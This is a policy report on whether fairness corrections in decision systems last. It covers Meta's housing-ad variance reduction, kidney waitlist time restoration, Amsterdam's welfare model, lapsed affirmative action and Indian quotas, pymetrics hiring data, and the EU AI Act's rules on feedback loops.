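| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
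| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

If 40% of housing ads had exceeded the limit on race without the VRS, the live result for the second version would mean that about 18% still exceeded it.

Hardly any of the simulated interventions in the earlier sections have a live result to compare with. Here, the simulator ranked the two versions correctly but overstated how well both worked. The engineers attribute the overstatement to the extra infrastructure a live system needs and to the simulator's imperfect copy of the auctions. The simulator's task was also easier than most, since it only had to predict who would win an auction, not how people would respond to the ads they saw.

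### The official review

The settlement measured success by "coverage", the percentage of housing ads with a variance below a given limit. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions and a 10% limit on variance for estimated race, a court letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set coverage targets of 72.2% by the end of April 2023, 76.1% by the end of August and 81.0% by the end of December.

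Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government approved, checked the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target in late 2023. Eight months later, Guidehouse found that coverage had risen further.

| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
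| Within 10% on estimated race | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Within 5% on estimated race | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Within 10% on sex | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Within 5% on sex | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |

These reviews are unusual because they follow a deployed intervention over several periods. But each period covers a new set of ads, all with the VRS on, so the rise could reflect a better controller or a different mix of ads. The reviews also don't estimate how many ads would have met the limits without correction.

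Guidehouse calculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms the arithmetic, but an error in the totals could have gone unnoticed. Guidehouse also found some problems with the data. For example, when Meta's software drew samples of users to estimate the eligible audience in late 2023, only about 73% of the samples were complete. Guidehouse concluded that the effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

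A more basic problem is that the targets count impressions rather than people, as researchers from Princeton and the University of Southern California point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half of the impressions. If the eligible ratio is also 50%, the variance is zero.

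Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, however many impressions it receives. Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on those, and found that the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could reach its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't allege that Meta did this, but the published coverage figures don't rule it out.

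### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues also tested the VRS from the outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran two copies of each ad for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 per copy. They declared one copy as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and left the other undeclared.

The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. None was really for housing, since Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads. The researchers chose ads they expected Meta to show unevenly without a correction. They drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran 18 pairs of ads to test for race and 18 to test for gender.

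In all 18 tests, racial variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. With the VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS, so there was much less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of all the ads that ran with the VRS on, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This makes the result partly circular, because a system that pushed every ad towards the same wrong mix would also score well. But the shift in who saw the ads doesn't depend on that estimate. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

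In that case, the VRS took impressions away from Black users. It moves each ad's audience towards the makeup of the eligible audience, whichever group is overrepresented, and does not try to compensate a group for having seen fewer housing ads in the past.

On average, ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. The settlement did not bar Meta from passing this added cost on to advertisers.

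The researchers could turn the VRS on only by labeling an ad as a housing ad, so these figures would also include the effects of anything else Meta does differently for housing ads. The two copies of each ad had different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so some of the difference in cost could come from other advertisers' bids. The researchers repeated every test on three audiences to reduce this problem. Costs might also be different for a campaign that ran for weeks, since the VRS took a few hours to start working and these ads ran for only a day.

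### Levelling down

Levelling down means making groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the worse-off group. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, and a correction changes this to 390 women and 380 men. The gap shrinks from 200 people to 10, but the ad now reaches fewer women and fewer men.

Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), an explainer from a US non-profit, warns that Meta could meet the settlement's targets in this way. Imana and colleagues saw this happen in four of their six tests with the hair product ad, where both groups' reach fell. In a fifth, one group's reach fell a lot and the other's didn't rise to match. Six tests of one ad can't show how common this was among real housing ads, but they do show that variance can fall without more people in any group seeing the opportunity.

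An intervention can improve fairness without levelling down. As an alternative, Imana and colleagues divided the same $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people than the VRS did, and this held for Black, white, male and female users.

Advertisers couldn't adopt this method themselves, because Meta's advertising guide, *Special Ad Categories*, bars them from choosing the gender of a housing ad's audience. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates the VRS already relies on. Equal budgets wouldn't always give equal exposure, though, since some groups cost more to reach. A simpler fix, which Imana and colleagues also suggest, would be to keep the VRS but prevent it from reducing an ad's total impressions.

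### Where no target applied

Meta voluntarily extended the system to credit and employment ads, where it had no legal target to meet. Imana and colleagues tested it there by rerunning the hair product ad, declaring it as a credit or employment ad.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of its audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| Not declared (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
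| Housing | 43–44% |

The credit and employment versions of the ad stayed over the 10% limit, close to the uncorrected result. This result comes from a single ad on three audiences, and Meta hasn't published the limits it uses for credit and employment. Still, the software was already running in all three categories, which suggests that the correction was strong for housing because the settlement set targets there.

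### After the oversight ended

The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running for housing ads since then. The latest review on the Justice Department's case page covers May to August 2024. That page was last updated in January 2025, and the department's separate page of compliance updates, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, dates from the same month.

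Meta's limits on what advertisers can choose have lasted longer. In May 2026, a month before the settlement was due to end, Meta still required advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads, and barred them from selecting an audience by gender or postcode. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a Meta help page about these ad categories that was still live in late August. But such rules long predate the VRS and don't depend on it, and Meta's guide doesn't mention it, so their survival is weak evidence that anyone still corrects delivery.

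Outsiders could check fairly cheaply whether Meta still applies the correction by repeating the paired test. If an ad declared as housing now reaches the same audience as an undeclared copy, Meta has probably turned the correction off or greatly weakened it.

Such a test might also help show whether the VRS had any lasting effect. The existing evidence suggests it didn't. Imana and colleagues published their tests more than two years after the launch, and the undeclared ads still had a racial variance above 10% every time. Most of those ads were of kinds the VRS had never covered, so they can't show exactly what would happen to housing ads without it. But nothing in the VRS's design would make its correction unnecessary, because it changes each ad's bids while that ad runs, and the next ad starts again from the ordinary delivery system.

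The VRS therefore limited the gap in who saw housing ads, at least until August 2024. It acted on one link in the data loop, the effect of the software's predictions on who sees an ad. Neither evaluation measured whether the more balanced audiences changed later clicks or predictions, or helped anyone find a home.

### Returning lost waiting time

The correction to the US kidney waiting list was simpler because it required no predictions. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well someone's kidneys work. Until recently, common formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result, about 16% higher in a 2009 version. Patients start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or they begin dialysis, and longer waits give them higher priority.

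Suppose a Black patient and a non-Black patient of the same age and sex both have test results that give an estimate of 18. The 2009 formula raises the Black patient's estimate to about 20.9. The non-Black patient starts building up waiting time immediately, while the Black patient has to wait until their kidneys get worse. That lost time counts against the Black patient whenever a suitable kidney becomes available.

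The national transplant network banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to look for Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed. If a race-neutral formula would have put a candidate's kidney function at 20 or below on an earlier date, the hospital had to ask the network to count their waiting time from that date.

The Associated Press reported in *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant* (2024) that more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time by mid-March 2024. More than 2,800 of them, or about one in five, had since received a transplant.

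Some of those people would have received a kidney by then anyway, so the count doesn't measure how much the correction raised their chances of a transplant. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare their transplant rate with the rate expected from their old waiting times. Because kidneys are scarce, moving one candidate up the list moves others down, so a full evaluation would also look at people whose waiting times didn't change.

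The correction also couldn't help people who had died while waiting. Others may never have joined the list because the inflated estimate made their kidneys look healthier than they were, and a hospital can't correct the waiting time of someone it never registered.

This was only partly a feedback loop. The formula worsened people's prospects, since a later transplant usually means more time on dialysis, and the lost time lowered their priority in later decisions. But those decisions weren't used to update the formula, so its error persisted without growing.

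That made a lasting repair much easier. The restored time stays on each candidate's record without further intervention, and new candidates don't lose time this way because the old formulas are gone. The result depends on that permanent ban, because the same gap would have opened again among new candidates if hospitals had restored the lost time but kept the formulas. The correction also addressed only one cause of unequal access to transplants, so it doesn't show that the wider gap between Black and white patients has closed.

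### A fairness correction that didn't carry over

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city hoped it would be fairer than its caseworkers and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes what happened.

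The Smart Check model had a selective labels problem because it learned from past investigations, and the city had no results for applications that nobody had investigated. If the model had gone into regular use, it would also have influenced which cases produced the next round of data.

The designers left out nationality and gender, but the first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

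One standard way to do this is to weight the records. Suppose investigators found a problem in half of 200 investigations of foreign nationals and a quarter of 800 investigations of Dutch nationals, which is 30% of all investigations. The table shows the weights that bring both groups to that 30% rate.

| | Cases | Weight per case | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, problem found | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
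| Foreign, no problem found | 100 | 1.4 | 140 |
| Dutch, problem found | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| Dutch, no problem found | 600 | 0.93 | 560 |

Weighting the cases removes the link between nationality and problems from the model's training data. This helps if the link came from biased investigations, but it can't supply the results of investigations that never took place.

On the old data, the reweighted version of Smart Check treated the nationality groups much more equally. But in a live pilot on new applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

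The reason the bias changed direction is unclear. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old records, or the reweighting may have changed how the model treated unchecked combinations of characteristics. A short pilot also produces few mistaken flags in each group, so chance could explain part of the change.

Smart Check acted on the data loop, but the city ended the pilot before retraining the model on cases it had flagged. There were therefore no later rounds to measure, and the intervention neither held the gap steady nor broke the loop permanently. The pilot did reveal the new bias before it entered the training data. If the city had relied on the test with old records, investigations of wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals would have been used to train the next model.

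## Quotas and preferences that were later withdrawn

None of the deployed systems in the previous section clearly shows what happens after a fairness correction ends. More direct evidence comes from cases where governments and courts imposed preferences for a group on employers, universities and voters, then later lifted them. People rather than algorithms made the decisions in these cases, but the feedback loop was similar, because who gets hired or elected today can affect who applies, who runs for office and whom decision-makers trust next time.

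An employer may still favour a group voluntarily after a requirement to do so lapses, but a state ban forbids the preference for everyone it covers. Gains that survive a lapse may therefore still depend on someone continuing the preference by choice.

### Employers that lost their federal contracts

Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, required companies with US government contracts to take "affirmative action" in employment. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to compare its workforce with the qualified workers available locally. If it employed too few minority workers, it had to set goals and make a good-faith effort to meet them. Enforcement was light. The government had barred 43 companies from contracts by 2001, and officials reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004.

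Companies often gain and lose contracts, so the rule started and stopped applying to different workplaces in different years. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used these changes in an event study, which lines workplaces up by the number of years before or after an event. He compared each workplace's Black share of employees with its own share just before the event, and with the trend at workplaces that never had a contract. The main sample covers 36,030 workplaces between 1978 and 2004.

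| Period | Yearly change in Black share, relative to workplaces that never had a contract |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 points |
| After the first contract | +0.18 points |
| Before the last contract ended | +0.32 points |
| After the last contract ended | +0.17 points |

The flat trend before the first contract suggests that future contractors weren't already changing faster than other workplaces. Five years after the first contract, the Black share of employees was about 0.8 percentage points higher, and it rose by about 0.8 points more in the five years after the last contract ended. Before regulation, Black people made up 13.5% of employees at these workplaces and 15.0% of the local working-age population, so 0.8 points is about half of that difference.

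Growth roughly halved when regulation ended. To check whether the end of regulation was the cause, Miller assigned the workplaces random false end dates and found no slowdown after them. The gains persisted more strongly at workplaces that had been contractors for longer.

The expectation of another contract doesn't seem to explain why employers kept hiring more Black workers. Among workplaces that had gone four years without a contract, only about 8% won one the next year, yet the Black share of their workers was still rising. The share also grew similarly whether or not the workplace later became a contractor again.

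Kurtulus (2016), an earlier analysis of some of the same data, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Miller reports that it found the rule initially raised the Black share by less than 0.1 points, a gain that disappeared within about four years of a firm becoming a contractor. Miller argues that such comparisons understate the effect because they count former contractors as unregulated, although the rule still affects their workforce. Kurtulus also gave every firm equal weight. Over 70% of the firms in Miller's sample had a single workplace, and the rule had little effect on those, so Miller's result is mainly about larger companies.

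That result may also be specific to its period. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* found that the same order did not raise the Black share of workers in firms that became subject to it between 2001 and 2014, so there was no such gain to preserve after the order stopped applying. Its analysis of audited workplaces suggests that firms could comply with the law as written without making changes that mattered to workers.

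### Police forces after their court orders ended

From the 1970s, US courts ordered many police forces to hire or promote more Black officers. Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, estimate that these plans raised Black employment by 4.5 percentage points in the lower ranks and 6.2 in the higher ranks, relative to national trends. (This is Amalia Miller, not Conrad Miller, who studied the contractors.)

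Miller and Segal's 2008 draft covers 479 law enforcement agencies, 117 of which had court-ordered plans. In the 67 agencies whose plans ended, they found no erosion of the gains over the next 15 years, compared with agencies that had not been sued. But Black employment in those 67 soon fell behind that in agencies whose plans continued.

Fifteen years may be too short to detect a reversal, because police careers are long. Suppose a force has 1,000 officers who each serve for 25 years, so it hires 40 a year. Normally 10% of recruits are Black. A court order raises this to 20% for ten years, which raises the Black share of the whole force from 10% to 14%. When the order ends, hiring immediately returns to 10%.

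For the next 15 years, everyone who retires joined before the order, when 10% of recruits were Black. New recruits are also 10% Black, so the force stays at 14%. The officers hired under the order then start to retire, and after another ten years the force is back at 10%. An evaluator who stopped after 15 years would have seen no erosion, even though hiring had gone back to normal on the first day.

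The contractor result is harder to explain this way because the Black share kept rising. Replacing departing workers at the old rate could hold the share steady but wouldn't raise it. Either employers were still hiring more Black workers than before, or their Black workers had become less likely to leave than other workers. Miller had no data on individual hires and departures to distinguish between these explanations.

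### Whether preferences weaken effort

Coate and Loury's pessimistic case depends on people training less when they can get a good job without training. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) tests this idea in university admissions. It examines what happened to students before they reached college when a US Supreme Court ruling allowed universities in three states to consider race again.

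In Texas, the racial gaps in school grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Minority students' improvements were mostly among those in the top half of test scores, whose reward for effort the policy had increased most. National data from the SAT, a college entrance exam, showed positive effects for both white and minority students, so falling white scores do not explain the narrower gaps.

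A preference can raise effort by increasing how much hard work improves a student's chance of admission. Suppose hard work raises a student's chance of getting into a selective university from 1% to 3%. If a preference changes those figures to 10% and 30%, the gain from working hard grows from 2 percentage points to 20. But a student whose chances become 90% without hard work and 95% with it gains only 5 points. Whether a preference encourages or discourages effort overall therefore depends on how many students are in each position, and in Texas it seems to have encouraged effort.

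This is good evidence against the claim that preferences generally make people try less. It doesn't show that preferences break the loop permanently, because the ruling restored a preference instead of ending one. If students worked harder because the reward was larger, a later ban would reduce that reward. Students who had already learned more would keep that advantage, but younger students might not work as hard.

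### What happened after bans

Some US states have banned affirmative action in state contracting, which had helped businesses owned by minorities and women win public contracts. *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* (2026) follows these businesses in restricted Census records. After a ban, the businesses gradually shrank. Black-owned businesses and larger firms cut the most jobs.

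Existing minority- and women-owned contractors were no more likely to close than other businesses, so they kept part of what they had built. But their workforces shrank, and new minority- and women-owned contractors became relatively less common. Closure rates alone would not have shown either change.

Evidence from education is mixed. In their 2008 draft, Miller and Segal cite Long (2004), who estimated a significant relative drop in minority applications to top universities in California and Texas as affirmative action was scaled back there. Card and Krueger (2005) found that highly qualified minority students were not deterred from applying. Both results can be true if the students who stopped applying had weaker records. Lutz (2005) found that when courts ended school desegregation plans, racial segregation and Black drop-out rates rose.

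The contrast with the federal contractors partly reflects what each group lost. A deregulated employer could keep using its recruiters, tests and contacts. The minority-owned firms lost an advantage that their customer was no longer allowed to offer. Fairness corrections that adjust a score, such as Meta's bid multiplier for housing ads, are more like the second case because the advantage disappears as soon as the operator removes the adjustment.

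### Reserved seats in India

India has reserved some elected offices for women and others for "scheduled castes", the groups once called untouchables. In Mumbai, a lottery decided which city council seats only women could contest, for one election at a time. In *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, Bhavnani (2009) compared open elections in seats that had been reserved for women the previous time with open elections in seats that hadn't. Because the reserved seats were chosen at random, this is one of the cleanest tests of what happens after a quota is withdrawn.

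According to Wikisum's *Bhavnani*, a set of students' notes on the study, women won 21.6% of the open seats in 2002 that had been reserved in 1997 and 3.7% of the others. At least one woman stood in 73% of the formerly reserved seats and 36% of the others.

Studies of other Indian quotas found much smaller effects:

| Former quota | Change in the group's chance of winning after the quota ended | Statistically clear? |
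|---|---|---|
| Women, Mumbai | +17.9 points (95% interval 7.0 to 28.8) | Yes |
| Women, villages in Birbhum, West Bengal | +5.7 points (−0.2 to 11.6) | No |
| Women, villages in Uttar Pradesh | +1 to +4 points in three pairs of elections | Yes |
| Women, villages in Rajasthan | −3 to +1 points in three pairs of elections | Only one result, which was negative |
| Scheduled castes, state legislatures after 2008 | +2.3 points (−1.4 to 6.0) | No |
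| Scheduled castes, state legislatures after 1974 | +5.2 points (−5.6 to 16.0) | No |

The Mumbai result covers only one election after the quota. According to Siasat's *Women win more than quotas*, changes to ward boundaries ruled out comparisons with other years. Much of the effect came from women who had won under the quota and stood again, so it could fade as they retire. Women won just over a fifth of the formerly reserved seats, a large improvement but far from equality.

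The results for scheduled castes come from *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?* (Bhavnani 2016). Officials had to round each district's entitlement to a whole number of reserved seats, so a district entitled to 2.6 seats might get three, while one entitled to 2.4 got two. Because officials didn't draw lots, Bhavnani used the part of each district's past quota that came from this rounding to estimate the quotas' lasting effect. The interval for 1974 is too wide to rule out a substantial gain, but the one for 2008 rules out a gain close to Mumbai's.

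By 2008, these quotas had been in place for more than 30 years, yet they did not increase the number of scheduled-caste candidates after they ended. Party leaders often declined to renominate politicians who had won under the quotas, and only about 3% of winners ran as independents. Parties could also still run scheduled-caste candidates in other seats where quotas continued. Bhavnani therefore expects that the quotas might have a larger lasting effect if all of them ended at once than if only a few did.

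The village results come from *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026), which followed more than 25,000 councils through four elections. Even the clear gains in Uttar Pradesh were small, since women there won 15–19% of open seats without a recent quota. Reserving a seat in two earlier elections generally helped no more than reserving it in the latest one.

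To find out why, the researchers telephoned the heads of village councils in Rajasthan. When someone answered the number of a woman elected under a quota, the woman herself picked up 9% of the time and a male relative 85%. In open seats, callers reached the elected person 76% of the time. Women in rural India are less likely than men to own a phone, which probably explains some of the difference. But some of the men said they were the real representative.

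If a woman holds a quota seat but her husband runs the council, voters learn little about how well women govern, and she gains little experience to use in the next campaign. In Jaipur, a large city in Rajasthan, callers reached 32% of women in quota seats, which may help explain why Mumbai's quota worked better than those in villages.

### What an automated rule could set off

Miller's preferred explanation for the lasting gains at former contractors is better screening. An employer sees only an imperfect signal of how good each applicant is. If the signal is less reliable for one group, few of its members stand out, and a selective employer hires few of them even if the groups are equally good.

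Suppose applicants' true quality averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer hires anyone it expects to be above 60. The employer has reliable information on group A, so its estimates for A have a standard deviation of 8, and about 11% of A pass. It has poorer information on group B, so its estimates for B stay closer to the average, with a standard deviation of 5, and only 2% pass. If a better test raises the standard deviation of B's estimates to 7, about 8% pass. An employer required to hire more of B has a stronger reason to pay for the test, and no reason to stop using it when the requirement ends.

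The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Regulated employers use more screening methods than similar unregulated ones. Workplaces also tend to have a higher share of Black employees when they grow, which is when employers usually screen more. Miller says he can't rule out other mechanisms, including changed beliefs and referrals.

Better screening is probably the easiest mechanism for an automated rule to reproduce, because approving more people from a little-known group produces the same kind of repayment records as the trial loans described earlier. The improvement won't last if the system changes only the final ranking and never learns from the extra approvals, or if it discards old data every few months.

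New outcomes can improve a model's estimate of a group, much as experience can change people's beliefs, but dislike can persist. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2008), in *Powerful Women*, studied whether having a female council leader changed villagers' opinions. According to Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood's summary of this research, two terms of exposure reduced doubts about women's competence but not dislike of female leaders. A hiring model trained on managers' ratings can reproduce the managers' dislike of a group, and hiring more people from that group would then add more biased ratings to its training data.

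Referrals could also help a gain last after the intervention ends. Workers often recommend people from their own social group, so a hiring algorithm that brings in more Black employees could lead to more Black applicants later, without any change to the algorithm. For the gain to last, the ordinary rule has to accept enough of those applicants once the intervention is over. This effect may be weaker for loans and advertisements, because borrowers and viewers don't usually choose the next borrower or viewer.

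A hidden system has more difficulty changing people's incentives. Students in Texas could respond to a public court ruling, but people who see housing ads cannot know that Meta has adjusted a bid. Hu and Chen's entry-job rule also relies on workers investing more in training. An automated rule meant to encourage effort would therefore have to be visible enough for people to know that their effort will be rewarded.

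## Why simulated interventions are seldom tested in deployment

A lender or employer could run an intervention for several years, withdraw it and keep measuring, which would answer many of the questions that simulations leave open. Hardly any have done so. Such tests are slow and hard to design, outside researchers rarely get the data, and the institution that pays for a test may see little of the benefit. Legal rules also make some interventions risky to try.

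### Tests that run for years and leak

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans and retrains its model each January on loans that ended the previous year. A loan made in year 1 ends in year 2 and first affects the model in January of year 3, so one turn of the data loop takes two years. With five-year loans, one turn takes six years.

Over such a long period, the two arms of a test can easily affect each other. Suppose the lender approves more group B applicants in half of its branches and learns from their repayments that the group is a better risk than it had thought. If all the branches share one model, the gap between groups narrows everywhere, and a comparison of the two halves shows little or no effect. The Los Angeles policing trial had a similar weakness, because both kinds of patrol day drew on the same crime records.

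Competition can cause the opposite error. Suppose a platform has 20 small creators who each get 50 views a day. It boosts ten of them, and each gains 20 views, half of them taken from the other ten. The boosted creators now get 70 views and the others get 40, so the boost seems to add 30 views. If the platform boosted all 20, they could take views only from larger creators, and each might gain just 10.

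The lender also needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which means approving some of them at random. If about 70% of them would repay, it takes roughly 320 loans to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points. On $1,000 loans at 10% interest, the lender loses an average of $230 per loan, so a single estimate costs about $74,000.

### A staggered rollout

A lender with branches in 60 towns could avoid most of these problems if the towns were far enough apart that people seldom borrowed in a different one. It would assign the towns to three sets of 20 by lottery:

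| Towns | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 | Years 5–6 | Years 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Intervention | Intervention | Ordinary rule | Ordinary rule |
| Late | Ordinary rule | Intervention | Intervention | Ordinary rule |
| Control | Ordinary rule | Ordinary rule | Ordinary rule | Ordinary rule |

Each set of towns would have its own model, trained only on its own loans. For each group, the lender would record how many people apply, how many it approves and how many repay. It would also track the credit scores of a fixed sample of residents, including people who never apply, because the intervention might change who applies. The lender would have to keep the lottery loans out of the training data, because they would otherwise act as exploration in the control towns too.

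In years 1 and 2, comparing the early towns with the rest shows the immediate effect of the new rule. In years 3 and 4, the early and late towns follow the same rule, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the loans the early towns have already made. Such a difference in approvals would be direct evidence of a feedback loop.

Years 7 and 8 test for a lasting break in the feedback loop. By then, the early and control towns follow the same rule, and their models have learned only from loans made under it. If the gap is still smaller in the early towns, the gain has outlasted the intervention. A recession wouldn't spoil the comparison if it affected all three sets similarly.

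The results would still be fairly imprecise. If the gap in approval rates typically varies by 6 points from town to town, a comparison of two sets of towns has a margin of error of about 4 points. It could detect a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10, but could not distinguish a closed gap from one of 3 points. Adding borrowers in the same towns would help only a little, because they share their town's history.

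The lender would lose about $1.8 million if it made lottery loans to both groups in every set and period. With five-year loans, the same design would take 24 years. The lender could get earlier results by counting missed payments instead of defaults, although many people who miss a payment eventually repay. A national online lender would find it much harder to separate its customers in this way.

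### Four million applications, but no second round

Outside researchers can't test an intervention in a deployed system themselves, so they depend on records that companies agree to share. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually good set of records, covering 4,197,168 job applications obtained from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

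Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model either recommends an applicant or doesn't, and Bommasani and colleagues believe employers very probably reject those it doesn't recommend.

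The researchers looked for adverse impact using the US "four-fifths rule", which flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of that of the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is above the 80% threshold.

But the rule is meant for individual jobs. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.62% had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications by Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the top group's rate, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, explains how pooling positions can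 hide this. If a tool often recommended Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns could cancel out.

A hiring model could create a feedback loop. The applicants it recommends are more likely to become employees, and a later model may be trained on data about those employees. If the first model recommends few Black applicants, the second could be trained on data from a workforce with fewer Black people in it.

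The data can't show whether this happened, because they don't include whom the employers hired or how well those people did the job. The data also provide little evidence on whether rejection changed what applicants did next, since 84% of applicants appear only once. The 25.87% figure combines four years of applications, so it doesn't show whether the problem was growing.

One of the study's methods could still help detect feedback loops. Software can score the same person repeatedly, so the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models to see whether anyone would be rejected by all of them, and nobody was. A company could do the same with successive versions of one model. If the recommendation rate for a fixed set of Black applicants fell from one version to the next, the change must have come from the model, because the applicants are the same. To find out whether the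 model's own recommendations caused the drop, the company could retrain a copy on people hired without them, and neither test would affect a real applicant.

Such checks need continued access, but the researchers' access was temporary. Their agreement with pymetrics ran until the end of 2025, barred them from passing on the data, and required them to delete it within 24 hours after the agreement ended. The company could remove confidential information from a draft, but it couldn't veto the findings.

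Even this was more openness than most hiring companies offer. Bommasani and colleagues say a lack of access to algorithms and their predictions holds back research, and they worry that their own results will discourage other companies from sharing data. They want legislators to consider making access compulsory, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

### A European duty to address feedback loops

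Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. High-risk uses include hiring software. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the companies that develop or sell these systems must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

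Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this duty explicitly covers only systems that learn while in use. A model that its provider retrains offline may instead fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Feedback loops can also arise in systems that don't learn while in use. A lender that retrains its model every January has much the same data loop as one whose model updates every night. A model that never changes can also sustain a loop if its refusals damage people's finances and it then refuses them again.

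The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Providers can also keep selling a system without meeting the new requirements if it was on the market before the relevant date and its design doesn't change significantly.

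Technical standards are supposed to turn broad duties into specific requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to speed them up by skipping the final vote on drafts that pass a public enquiry. Even so, the standard on bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in November 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN. The page's summary of the draft covers biased data and algorithm design, but not feedback loops. Another draft, on accuracy and robustness, the subject of Article 15, had not reached public enquiry by February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

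Providers therefore have no settled test to design for. A strict standard might require them to show that a gap stays closed after a correction ends, while a weak one might require only a documented countermeasure, whether or not it works. The Commission must publish guidance on how to monitor systems after sale by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first deadline.

### Measuring groups and treating them differently

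A company can't measure a gap between groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to each. If it closes the gap by giving each group its own cut-off, it treats people differently because of their group, which is legally much riskier.

The EU has made measurement somewhat easier. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. For companies that use high-risk systems rather than provide them, the article specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. It permits these companies to look for such bias but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't in itself authorise separate cut-offs.

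Two of Article 4a's safeguards would make it harder to test whether an intervention breaks a feedback loop for good. The sensitive data can't be shared with other parties, so a company relying on Article 4a couldn't give outside researchers individual records of ethnicity. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In the staggered rollout, a lender that believed it had closed the gap by year 4 might have to delete its records of group membership just before the years that would show whether the gap returned. The lender could argue that the bias isn't corrected until the follow-up is complete, but Article 4a doesn't settle the point.

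Such safeguards are reasonable because a list of customers' ethnicities could do great harm if misused. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked that the permission remain narrow and strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

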